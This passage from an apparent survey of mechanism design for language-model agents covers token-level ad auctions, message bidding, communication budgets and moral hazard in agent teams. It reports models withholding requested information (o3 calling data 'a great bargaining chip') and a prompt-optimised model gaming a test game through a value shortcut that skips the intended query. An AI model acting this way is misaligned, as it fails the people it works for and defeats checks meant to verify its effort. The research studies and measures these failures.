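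The VCG rule requires each agent's value for every possible distribution, but a language model supplies only the distribution it prefers. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume only that an agent prefers one distribution to another if, for every token, the first is at least as close to the agent's own probability and errs in the same direction. For example, an agent that wants (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2). The assumption does not rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2), because they err in opposite directions.

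### Why higher bids must bring better distributions

Dütting and colleagues set two requirements for a reasonable auction. Under payment monotonicity, an agent pays more for one bid than for another exactly when the first gets it a distribution it prefers. Otherwise the agent could look for a bid that gets a better distribution for less money. Under consistency, if one bid gets an agent a better distribution than a second bid does against some set of rival bids, the first never gets it a worse one than the second against any other set.

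Any auction that satisfies both payment monotonicity and consistency is equivalent to one with monotone aggregation, in which raising a bid never gives the bidder a less preferred distribution. When the rivals' bids are fixed, an agent's possible payments can always be ranked because they are numbers, and payment monotonicity puts the distributions it could obtain in the same order. Consistency then makes the ranking of the agent's bids the same whatever its rivals bid. The auctioneer can therefore relabel the bids so that a larger number always means a better distribution for the agent, without changing any outcome or payment.

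### A second price for a token

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A token auction has no single winner, but each random draw can have a similar threshold. If the resort's bid stays at 1 and the airline bids $b$, the airline's name has probability $(0.8b+0.1)/(b+1)$, which rises from 0.1 towards 0.8 as $b$ grows. The auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints the airline's name if the number is at most this probability. The airline pays the lowest bid that would have produced its name with the same draw.

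| Random number | Lowest bid that produces the airline's name | Result if the airline bids 2 | Airline pays |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.05 | 0 | Airline's name | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | Airline's name | 1.33 |
| 0.60 | 2.50 | Resort's name | 0 |
| 0.90 | None | Resort's name | 0 |

Over all possible draws, the airline pays 0.30 on average if it bids 2 and 0.45 if it bids 3. Dütting and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist for any monotone rule and any number of tokens. For a fixed random draw, an agent's bid changes the token at most once, from one that would be too common for the agent's taste if it bid zero to one that would be too rare. The agent's expected payment is

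$$z_i(b_i)=\frac12\int_0^{b_i}\Big(\lVert q(x)-p_i\rVert_1-\lVert q(b_i)-p_i\rVert_1\Big)\,dx,$$

where $\lVert q-p_i\rVert_1$ is the sum, over all tokens, of the gaps between the combined distribution and the agent's own.

This guarantee is weaker than that of the second-price auction. With two tokens, an airline that gains $v$ when its name replaces the resort's does best to bid $v$, for the same reason as in an ordinary second-price auction. But some replacements are worth more to the airline than others when there are thousands of tokens, so no single bid can match them all.

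### Averages and geometric averages

Dütting and colleagues also consider a log-linear rule, which takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one. With bids of 2 and 1, it gives about (0.55, 0.45) in the example above. Each rule corresponds to training one model for all the agents in a different way. The ordinary average matches retraining on the agents' data, mixed in proportion to their bids, while the log-linear rule matches reinforcement learning on the bid-weighted average of their rewards.

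Only the ordinary average is monotone. Suppose two agents' preferred distributions over three tokens are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both prefer a probability of 0.5 for the first token, but with equal bids the log-linear rule raises it to 0.56. An agent that increases its bid from almost nothing to match its rival's therefore moves that probability away from the value they both prefer. The threshold payments require monotonicity, so they do not work with the log-linear rule. The ordinary average also takes less computation, since the auctioneer can pick one agent with probability proportional to its bid and draw the token from that agent's model alone. Computing the payments still requires every agent's distribution.

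Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a custom version of Google's Bard, with one prompt for the fictitious Alpha Airlines and another for Beta Resort. As Alpha's share of the bids fell, the advertisements changed from promoting Alpha alone to promoting both brands, and then to promoting Beta alone. The ordinary average produced joint advertisements at every share tested from 75% down to 40%, while the log-linear rule did so only at 50% and 45%. In a second test, between Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel, the ordinary average produced advertisements around equal bids for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was an advertiser in the test. These single examples show that the rules can produce readable text, but because the bids were preset, they provide no evidence about how bidders would behave.

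### Problems with selling single tokens

The invented hotel names show that reasonable token choices can produce a bad advertisement. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* describes a related risk for bidders called the exposure problem. An airline might pay for a sentence about where to book cheap flights and then lose the token that would have been its name. A "not" could also reverse the meaning of words the airline has already bought. The paper also lists as a drawback that an advertiser's bill grows with the length of the text.

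Dütting and colleagues reply that language models themselves generate text one token at a time, so their next-token distributions already reflect preferences about whole texts. This defence seems incomplete, because a model's probabilities reflect how the text would continue if the same model kept writing, but in the auction a rival may supply the next word.

The token auction also assumes that agents report their distributions truthfully. Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an agent could gain by misreporting, but it is easy in the two-token example. Suppose the airline bids 2 and claims to want (1, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.2). The combined distribution becomes (0.7, 0.3), closer to what the airline actually wants, at an expected price of 0.39. If it reported truthfully, it would have to bid 6 and pay 0.76 to get the same distribution. The effect of misreporting is harder to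 predict for a long text, but an advertiser could prompt its model to mention the brand more insistently.

The auction also requires a lot of communication. Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues point out in *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) that every advertiser must supply a distribution and a bid for every token. The Bard demonstration avoided this by running both agents on one model with preset bids. Real advertisers would have to give the auctioneer their prompts to use this setup.

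### Bidding on finished texts

Feizi and colleagues propose that advertisers bid once, on a complete text. The platform first answers the user's question without advertising. The platform or the advertisers then write a version of the answer for each advertisement, and each advertiser bids on its own version. The platform predicts how likely users are to click and how satisfied they will be, and combines these predictions with the bids to choose a version. The framework leaves many choices open, including the payment rule.

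In MOSAIC, the auction in *Truthful Aggregation*, the platform generates several candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. MOSAIC then picks a reply at random, favouring those with a high total reported value, $R$, and those that an advertising-free model would be likely to write. It multiplies each reply's weight in the draw by $e^{R/\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the result closer to the advertising-free model.

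Suppose two replies have equal initial weights and $\tau$ is 1. The first is worth 2 to the airline and nothing to the resort, and the second is worth 1 to the resort and nothing to the airline. MOSAIC returns the first reply with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)$, or 0.73. Without the airline, the probability would be 0.27. The airline pays 0.46, which in this symmetric case equals the amount the resort loses on average because the airline takes part.

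Honest reporting is a dominant strategy in MOSAIC even with few candidate replies, because MOSAIC finds the exact optimum among lotteries over them. Advertisers also know the whole text before they value it, which removes the exposure problem. An advertiser can still lose money on average if it dislikes some of the replies, and staying out of the auction does not protect it from a reply that harms its brand.

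In tests with a small Llama 2 model and two advertisers per question, MOSAIC came close to its theoretical optimum with about 20 candidate replies. The candidates had to come from a model that was given the advertisers' identities. Otherwise the replies rarely mentioned the advertisers, who then had little reason to bid more for one reply than another.

Whether MOSAIC takes less computation than the token auction depends on the number of advertisers. For *n* advertisers and a reply of *L* tokens, the token auction needs *Ln* model runs. MOSAIC needs *M*(*L* + *n* + 1) runs for *M* candidates. With two advertisers, 200 tokens and 20 candidates, the token auction needs 400 runs and MOSAIC needs 4,060. However, MOSAIC can generate its candidates in parallel, so the user does not necessarily wait ten times as long.

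### Later designs

*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LAMA, a design that again works token by token and tries to repair the incentives. For every possible next token, each advertiser reports how much the best finished answer from that point would be worth to it, less a penalty for straying from the advertising-free model. LAMA tracks each advertiser's chance of winning, picks one at random according to those chances and draws the next token from the distribution implied by that advertiser's reports. When the answer is complete, one advertiser wins a link in it.

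LAMA also checks each report against the last one. The values an advertiser gives for the possible next tokens must combine to the value it previously gave for the text so far. An advertiser therefore cannot wait until the answer turns in its favour and then report values that contradict its earlier ones. At every step, an advertiser that has reported honestly so far does best by continuing to do so. In the practical version, only the winner pays, so an advertiser that influences much of the text but loses owes nothing.

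The researchers compared LAMA with MOSAIC and with a second-price auction in which each advertiser submits a finished reply. The tests used about 1,200 commercial search queries, three advertisers per query and predicted advertising values. Welfare in the table is the value to the winning advertiser minus the penalty for deviating from the advertising-free model.

| Method | Welfare | Platform revenue | Answer quality |
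|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMA | 0.521 | 0.831 | 66.5 |
| Second-price auction over finished replies | 0.508 | 0.750 | 65.6 |
| MOSAIC | 0.439 | 0.527 | 60.4 |

LAMA produced clearly more revenue than the simple auction but only slightly higher welfare. It took 3.5 to 3.9 times as long as writing an answer without advertising. When the researchers raised or lowered one advertiser's bid, that advertiser's profit was highest at the honest bid, as the theorem predicts.

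Few advertisers could calculate the values LAMA requires, so the platform estimates them from data on how users respond to advertisements. Advertisers must then trust estimates made by the company that collects their payments. The proof also assumes that only the winner benefits, but in one published example the answer recommends both Expedia and Tripadvisor, and Expedia is mentioned for free while Tripadvisor wins the link.

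Other designs change what advertisers buy. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) trains a model to read the bids and write the answer in a single run. Under ideal training, a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's expected clicks. But computing truthful payments would take too much computation, so advertisers pay what they bid and have a reason to bid below their true value. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes selling the right to amplify neurons in the model associated with a brand. Each advertiser chooses how many neurons to amplify from a menu of prices that its own bid cannot affect.

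The platform can also avoid joint writing by fixing the answer before the auction and selling places for advertisements between its passages. A higher bid can still reduce the bidder's clicks, because it may change the whole arrangement and put a rival's advertisement first, and users who click on that one never reach the bidder's. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful by Omission*, solve this by randomly leaving out advertisements, the early ones more often. If there are two advertisements and half of the users who see each one click on it, the platform shows the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 2/3. Each advertisement then has a 1/4 chance of being clicked, regardless of their order.

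Because order no longer matters, the platform can find the exact best arrangement and charge VCG-style payments for clicks. Honest bidding is then best on average over the random omissions and clicks, and advertisers as a group get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. The guarantee holds only if the platform knows the click rates and omitting one advertisement doesn't change how users respond to the others.

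## Deciding which messages are worth their cost

Once the requester has chosen agents for the software repair, those agents have to share what they learn. Suppose the search agent writes a 500-token report on the fault and sends it to four other agents. Writing the report and having each recipient read it once uses 500 + 4 × 500 = 2,500 tokens. Many systems also keep messages in a shared history that agents read again on every turn. If each recipient takes three turns, the total rises to 500 + 4 × 3 × 500 = 6,500 tokens, although rereading text that a model has already processed takes less computation.

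The report also takes up room in each recipient's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. An agent with 8,000 free tokens can read at most 16 reports of this length. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such communication to the transaction costs of coordinating people inside a firm.

How far messages can be shortened depends on how the agents divide the work. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five styles of message, from an agent's full output to its conclusion alone, and found that none was best in every setting. Conclusions alone worked fairly well in a fixed sequence of roles, where each agent knew how to use the previous one's result, but poorly when two agents each held half of the evidence. Huang and colleagues therefore propose messages with three parts: what the agent did or wants done next,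 the evidence for it, and the result. On questions that combine facts from two passages, a Qwen3-32B team using this format scored 61.5 with 4,821 tokens per question, while a debate among agents scored 60.3 with 12,258. The format makes cooperative agents more efficient, but it does not stop an agent from deliberately leaving out evidence.

### Bidding for the right to speak

One way to limit messages is to charge for them. In DALA, which Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Cost-Effective Communication*, agents bid for the right to speak. Each agent drafts a message, and a neural network predicts how much the team would benefit if everyone read it. DALA turns this prediction into a bid:

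$$b_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{v_i-\bar v}{\sigma L_i}\right).$$

Here $v_i$ is the predicted value of agent $i$'s message, $L_i$ is the message's length in tokens, and $\bar v$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted values in that round. An agent stays silent if its message's predicted value is no higher than average. The others send keywords, a summary or the full message, depending on how high the message's value per token is.

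The auctioneer selects the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within the round's token budget. It then charges each winner by the VCG rule, as in the task auctions. Suppose there is room for two messages of equal length, and the search, repair and checking agents bid 5, 4 and 3. The search and repair agents win, and each pays 3 because the checking agent would have won a place if either had been absent.

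The payment in DALA is a deduction from the agent's reward during training, not a sum of money. The rest of the reward depends on the team's progress, so reinforcement learning favours messages that help the team enough to outweigh the deduction. The deduction applies only to sending a message. Agents need different incentives to put effort into finding something worth sending.

Fan and colleagues state that VCG payments make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. The usual proof assumes that each agent's reward depends only on its own value and payment, but in DALA all agents benefit from the team's progress, whoever speaks. Suppose that the bids above measure contributions to progress and that progress and payments count equally in the reward. If the repair agent speaks, the team gains 9 and the agent pays 3, for a reward of 6. If it stays silent, the checking agent speaks instead, the team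 gains 8 and the repair agent pays nothing, for a reward of 8. The repair agent therefore does better by staying silent, even though the team does worse. DALA limits this problem by calculating bids from a network that it trains to predict accurately, so any honesty in the bids comes mainly from that training.

The auction also counts length twice, once in the bid, which is value per token, and again in the budget. Suppose there is room for 300 tokens. A 300-token message worth 6 gets a bid of 0.02, and a 100-token message worth 3 gets a bid of 0.03, so the auctioneer sends the short message and leaves 200 tokens unused. This preference for short messages may still help in practice. When Fan and colleagues based bids on total value instead, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 84.3% to 79.2%, and average token use over two tests rose by about half.

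Fan and colleagues tested DALA with a 2023 version of GPT-4 and divided the information for each question among the agents. The table compares DALA with a single model, a debate, and AgentPrune-R, which removes communication links between agents. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DALA | 84.3% | 0.38 million | 96.2% | 6.2 million |
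| AgentPrune-R | 84.0% | 0.96 million | 95.8% | 7.5 million |
| Debate | 83.7% | 1.50 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| Single model | 82.1% | 0.15 million | 85.4% | 3.5 million |

DALA's accuracy is close to AgentPrune-R's, so its main advantage is using fewer tokens. The size of that advantage on MMLU is uncertain, because Fan and colleagues also report 0.18 million tokens for DALA, which fits their other averages better. The payments seem to matter. When Fan and colleagues removed them from the reward, average token use rose from 3.2 to 6.2 million and MMLU accuracy fell to 77.5%, below the single model's.

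Fan and colleagues also report that agents learned "strategic silence". With a budget of 100,000 tokens for MMLU, agents stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time, depending on the subject. With ten times that budget, they stayed silent 3% to 6% of the time. These lower figures do not fit the bidding formula. Under the formula, agents at or below the average stay silent, and every round must have at least one such agent, so a rate of 3% would require more than 30 agents. One developer trained all the agents on a shared goal, so the experiments measure efficiency and do not show how providers with separate interests would bid.

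### Choosing how much to say

A requester could also work out how much information is worth sending. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, do this for a shopper who describes a product to an AI assistant and then chooses among its recommendations. They charge for the description according to its mutual information with the shopper's preferences. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

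$$I(H;M)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(H\mid M)}{p(H)}\right],$$

where $H$ is what the shopper wants and $M$ is the message.

For example, suppose a software fault is equally likely to be in any of 16 files. A message that narrows it down to four files conveys log₂(16/4) = 2 bits, and a message that names the file conveys 4 bits. Dong and colleagues measure search in the same way, so finding the right option among $n$ equally likely ones requires an amount of search proportional to $\log n$. Searching the remaining four files therefore takes another 2 bits. The total is 4 bits however the work is divided, so the best choice is to use only communication or only search, whichever uses fewer resources per bit.

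Something similar happens in the shopping model if the assistant can choose how closely to follow the message. Dong and colleagues represent preferences and products as directions in a space with $d$ features, and they measure a match on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is typical of a random product. When $d$ is large, their formulas imply that the best match is approximately

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-2(I+\log n)/d}}.$$

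Because only the sum of $I$ and $\log n$ matters, the shopper should either describe the product in detail and receive one recommendation, or say nothing and search through many.

The answer changes if the assistant draws each recommendation at random from its beliefs about what the shopper wants, which Dong and colleagues consider a natural default for generative AI. Suppose the message matches the shopper's preferences at 0.8. Recommending exactly what the message describes gives a match of 0.8, but one random draw gives only about 0.8² = 0.64, because the draw adds its own errors. Extra draws recover some of this loss, so some search is worthwhile even if communication costs less. The best policy then combines a partial description with several recommendations. If communication costs more than a threshold, the shopper should rely on search alone. When the number of features is limited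 and communication costs very little, a single recommendation can also be best, because even a second option adds a fixed search cost.

Dong and colleagues state that their assistants are not strategic, so the result is about efficiency. It also does not translate directly into tokens, because a long message may convey no information. Their measure is only twice as high for searching 100 options as for searching 10, but a model that reads 100 proposed repairs processes about ten times as many tokens as one that reads 10.

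### A fixed budget for the team

Many developers set a limit on total tokens. A team is then worth using only if it does better than a single agent that uses the same number of tokens for its own reasoning. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse the choice between a team and a single agent for yes-or-no questions. They measure an agent's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect accuracy. A single agent's edge grows in proportion to $B^\beta$, where $B$ is its budget and $\beta$ measures how much it benefits from extra computation.

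In the team, groups of $b$ agents vote and pass the majority answer to the next layer, where groups vote again. When the edge is small, each layer multiplies it by approximately

$$g=\gamma\,[\rho+(1-\rho)a_b].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the reliability of the messages, with 1 meaning perfect, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The number $a_b$ is the gain from a majority vote of $b$ independent agents, which is 1.875 when $b$ is 5. If $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.2, then $g$ is 1.36 and each layer strengthens the team's answer. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.6 and $\rho$ rises to 0.6, then $g$ is 0.81 and each layer moves the answer closer to chance.

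Every extra layer needs $b$ times as many agents, so the team's edge grows as its budget to the power $s=\log g/\log b$. With a large enough budget, the team beats the single agent if $s>\beta$. In the first example $s$ is 0.19, so the team can win only if doubling the single agent's budget would raise its edge by less than about 14%. Liu and colleagues also prove that $s$ cannot exceed 1/2, so voting teams of this kind gain nothing on tasks where doubling one agent's budget raises its edge by more than 41%.

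Longer messages leave less of the budget for agents, because each message uses about twice its length, once to write and once to read. But longer messages can also be more reliable, which raises $g$. The best length stays the same or increases as the budget grows. Even then, the gains stop once the remaining communication errors cancel out the benefit of another vote. Layers help only because the context window is limited, since one agent that could read all the original answers would do at least as well. Liu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated votes, not on language models, and their agents have no interests of their own.

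Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested real models on tasks where agents hold different facts. They limited each team to 64, 256 or 1,024 delivered tokens, counting every copy sent to a recipient. In one task, one agent knew an error code, and another had a manual listing 16 or 64 codes and whether the machine needed service for each. With 64 tokens, a fixed rule that sent as many manual entries as possible led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the first agent sent the code before the second replied, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 correctly. With 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fitted into one message, and all 100 answers were again correct.

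Asking first mattered less when the message was compact. A 64-entry manual took 460 tokens in the ordinary format but about 30 in a denser code, and with that code a single message did as well as a question and reply. A 1,024-entry manual in code fitted within 256 tokens, but the receiving model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 after Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason. Limiting message length can therefore require more reasoning from the recipient.

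A question and reply can also use fewer message tokens but more tokens in total. With the 64-token budget, asking first delivered 28 message tokens per case, compared with 61 for the single message. But it took three model calls instead of one, and total use rose from about 4,700 tokens to 12,200. Larger message budgets did not always help. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B failed to send the code in 1 case out of 100 with a 64-token budget, 4 with 256 tokens and 6 with 1,024.

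Some messages are accurate but too brief to be useful. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent's honest estimate of the chance of a match is 50%. Combining these estimates still gives 50%, but if the agents exchange the connector types, they can tell whether the two match. In a harder version of this task, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while sharing the underlying facts gave 60. The experiments concern efficiency and skill rather than strategic behaviour. In all these tests, software copied the facts that agents chose to send, so agents could omit facts but not falsify them.

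### Withholding help when messages are free

Lower costs do not ensure that agents share what they know. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues described earlier, sending information was free, but several capable models often failed to answer requests. The researchers also paid agents to share, so this study bears more directly on incentives. Refusing a request did not increase an agent's own revenue, so agents had no strategic reason to withhold information.

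Yadav and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market. The low rate for o3-mini adds to the doubt about whether it withheld information deliberately, although written reasoning may not reveal why a model acts.

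To test the two remedies mentioned earlier, the researchers either explicitly told agents to request what they needed, answer requests and submit finished tasks, or paid them $1,000 for each truthful piece of information they sent. A completed task was worth $10,000. The table shows the average number of tasks completed. The scripted policy completed about 204.

| Model | Original instructions | Explicit procedure | Sharing bonus |
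|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which suggests that o3 responded to the payment. However, the remedies matched the two kinds of failure less closely than Yadav and colleagues suggest. They classify GPT-5-mini as a model that withholds, but it improved more with instructions than with the bonus. Instructions also nearly doubled o3's output without changing its payoff. Some apparent refusals may therefore come from misunderstanding what cooperation requires.

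Hiding other agents' earnings, public system messages and each agent's own past notes raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average by 15%, perhaps because Claude had used this information to coordinate.

A sharing bonus would be harder to use in the software repair. With four pieces of information per task, bonuses in the experiment could add up to 40% to a task's cost. Some models also began sending information that nobody had requested. The experimenters could limit this because their software ignored duplicates and had access to the true value of every piece. A requester who cannot check what agents send might pay for useless or false messages.

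## Costly effort that others cannot see

Effort can be even harder to reward than messages, because the requester may never see it. Moral hazard, such as the checking agent's incentive to skip the tests, is also harder to prevent in a team, because the final result depends on every agent's effort.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in 1982. Suppose running the tests costs the checking agent's provider 1 dollar and raises the expected value of the repair by 2 dollars. If three providers split the value equally, the checker's provider receives only 67 cents of the extra 2 dollars and loses 33 cents by running the tests. In general, an effort that costs $c$ and adds $\Delta Y$ to the team's output benefits the team when $\Delta Y>c$, but it benefits the agent making it, which receives a share $\alpha$ of the output, only when $\alpha\,\Delta Y>c$.

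Giving the checker a larger share does not solve this. The checker needs at least half of the value, and if the search and repair agents face the same choice, each of them also needs at least half, so the shares would add up to more than the whole. Holmström's central result is that when effort is hidden and the agents must divide exactly what the team earns, there is generally no division that leads all of them to put in the efficient amount of effort.

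### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this problem into a text game. In its main version, two agents each own a case with several options. Every option has a published value, but one is secretly unsafe, and the correct choice is the most valuable safe option. For example, agent 1's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the first is unsafe, so it should choose the option worth 8.

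Each agent can first answer an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest value, and earn 0.35. Alternatively, it can pay a query cost $k$, usually 0.10, to learn which option in the other agent's case is unsafe. An agent that queries can post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Each agent then reads the board and chooses an option in its own case. A correct choice earns 0.15, and if both choices are correct, the team earns a further 1.00 to divide.

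The table gives one agent's payoff with an equal split, assuming that warnings are accurate and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly.

| Who queries | Payoff when *k* = 0.10 | Payoff when *k* = 0.20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both agents | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Only the other agent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Only this agent | −0.10 | −0.20 |

Let $w_L$ be the reward for the easy question and $n\,w_T$ the total value of team success among $n$ agents. If the other agents query, an agent that also queries gains its share of that total, $\alpha\,n\,w_T$. It gives up $w_L$ and pays $k$. The reward for its own correct choice doesn't affect the comparison, because that choice depends on someone else's query. Querying therefore pays when

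$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac{w_L+k}{n\,w_T}=\frac{0.35+k}{2\times0.50}=0.35+k.$$

At a query cost of 0.10, each agent needs a share of 0.45, so an equal split is enough. At 0.20, each needs 0.55, which no division can provide because the two shares would have to add up to 1.10. The query is still worth making for the team, since both agents earn 0.45 if they both query and 0.35 if neither does. At every cost between 0.15 and 0.30, querying is worthwhile for the team, but no division gives both agents a large enough share to do it.

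Even agents with a sufficient share may not cooperate. Neither agent gains by querying alone, so it is always an equilibrium for neither to query. At a cost of 0.10, an agent with an equal share should query only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will. In a team of ten, it would have to be about 99% sure of each of the others.

### Understanding an incentive and acting on it

Malenfant tested the formula by pairing each model with a scripted partner that always queried, and the team succeeded exactly when the tested model queried too. Malenfant instructed the models to pursue their own payoff, and each made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The error in the table is the average gap between the predicted share and the share at which a model began to query more than half the time.

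| Model | Error | Queried at a loss to itself | Queried when indifferent | Queried at a gain to itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switch | 70% | 79% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | No switch | 98% | 100% | 100% |

All five models understood the payoffs, scoring at least 99.7% on separate questions about which action had the higher payoff. Only Sol and Nemotron consistently chose that action. The small error for Opus is misleading because it measures only behavior near the boundary. Just below the boundary, where querying lowered its payoff by 0.05, Opus queried 15% of the time. Where querying lowered its payoff by more, it queried 59% of the time.

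The models' stated reasons differed in the same way. Sol and Nemotron compared the two payoffs and took the higher one. Fable usually wrote that the query had the lower payoff but declined to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Muse sometimes cited a "public safety duty" and sometimes followed its payoff. These explanations fit the choices but may not be what caused them. The game labels the hidden option "unsafe", and the prompt instructed the models to write a line of reasoning that included a check on safety or format, so the wording may have encouraged some models to put safety first.

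Willingness to query in this test did not predict cooperation in the full game, where both agents were language models and had to complete every step. With an equal split and a query cost of 0.20, Sol never queried with a scripted partner but queried 78% of the time in the full game. Fable almost always queried with the scripted partner but only 1% of the time in the full game. One possible reason is that the scripted test guaranteed that a query would prevent an unsafe choice, while in the full game the agents could fail to write or read a warning. Sol may have been responding to the objective, since the scripted test stressed private payoff and the full game is scored on the agents' average result.

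Even when queries were free, none of Fable's teams succeeded. Fable queried 56% of the time, but only 6% of its chances to use a warning ended in a correct choice. Weaker models had similar trouble. Gemma-2-2B queried at 78% of its opportunities, but the information led to a correct decision at only 9%. Training on scripted examples of the whole sequence raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 1% to 65%. The same training taught the smaller Qwen3-0.6B to query but left its team success below 1%.

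Team size also affected the models differently. As teams grew from two agents to ten, Opus's query rate fell from 90% to 15%, as the formula predicts for an agent that doubts its partners. Sol still queried 96% of the time, but its ten-agent teams succeeded in only 69% of games because a team fails if even one agent doesn't query.

### A shortcut around the query

Malenfant next used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews scored samples of its own runs and rewrites its instructions. With the new prompts, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents could now choose correctly without the information that queries were supposed to provide.

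In the main version of the game, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one. This pattern is visible only in the scores from many games. In three separate optimisation runs, Muse learned to reject the option with the highest value and take the next one. In the example above, agent 1 would skip the option worth 13 and correctly choose the one worth 8. A pair that knows this rule can also answer the easy questions and earn 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 if both query, so the shortcut is the better policy as long as the pattern holds.

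To expose it, Malenfant kept the optimised prompts fixed and changed which option was unsafe. When the unsafe option no longer depended on value, Muse's team success fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, it fell to zero, because Muse kept rejecting the most valuable option, which was now safe. The games were not too hard, since Muse succeeded in 89% and 100% of them, respectively, with its original prompt.

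A success rate alone is poor evidence of effort. GEPA produced three prompts for Opus that all had 100% success in the original game, so a requester who saw only those scores could not have told them apart. With one prompt, Opus queried every time and still succeeded every time under both new patterns. With the other two, it hardly ever queried and failed in the same way as Muse.

Malenfant's remedy is CREDIT, short for Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer. It creates four versions of each training game with identical visible text. The versions differ in whether each agent's unsafe option is its most valuable or its second most valuable, so no fixed rule about values can solve all four. CREDIT then replays each version with and without an agent's query and compares the scores, including the cost of the query and the lost reward for the easy question.

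Suppose both agents query and score an average of 0.55. If one answers the easy question instead, the average falls to 0.20 when its partner guesses wrongly and rises to 0.775 when its partner guesses correctly. CREDIT first trains the choice to query by comparing the worst results, 0.55 and 0.20, which favors querying. It then trains the warning and the use of the warning separately, and finally trains all three together. The final stage adds a bonus for a query only if it improves the score in every version. Here the bonus is zero, because answering the easy question scores higher when the partner guesses correctly. All three Opus runs ended with this profile, so CREDIT's success with Opus probably comes from the earlier stages rather than the bonus.

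With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried, warned and chose correctly in every test game under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B reached 42% team success in the original game, compared with 3% under GEPA, and often failed to use the warnings it received. CREDIT also leads models to make unnecessary queries. When the least valuable option is always unsafe, an agent can choose the most valuable one without querying, but Muse and Opus still queried every time. The query improved the result in 7% of cases for Muse and in none for Opus.

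### Paying for success or for each contribution

CREDIT changes only how agents learn, but a requester can also change their payoffs. Holmström's result assumes that the agents divide exactly what the team earns, and a requester can avoid this condition by holding deposits that the agents forfeit if the team fails. Suppose a query costs 0.20 and each agent leaves a deposit of 0.10, which it gets back only if the team succeeds. Two agents that query still earn 0.45 each. An agent that answers the easy question while its partner queries earns 0.50 minus the lost deposit, or 0.40, so it does better to query. The requester never has to observe the query. However, an agent that does its part can lose its deposit through its partner's mistake, and each agent may still expect the other to do nothing.

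Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, combine a penalty of this kind with rewards for individual work. In their mechanism, MAC-SPGG, models answer a question one after another. Each sees either the previous answer or all the earlier ones, and the last model's answer is final. The name refers to a sequential public goods game, in which people take turns contributing to something that benefits everyone. Agent $i$ receives

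$$R_i=-\ell_i+\frac{\rho}{n}\,C-P\cdot\mathbf 1(C<B)+\gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the agent's cost, such as the tokens it uses, and $C$ is the score of the final answer. The second term gives each of the $n$ agents an equal share of a reward that grows with $C$. The third penalizes every agent by $P$ if $C$ falls below a threshold $B$. The last is a bonus, scaled by $\gamma$, that grows with both the agent's own score $c_i$ and $C$.

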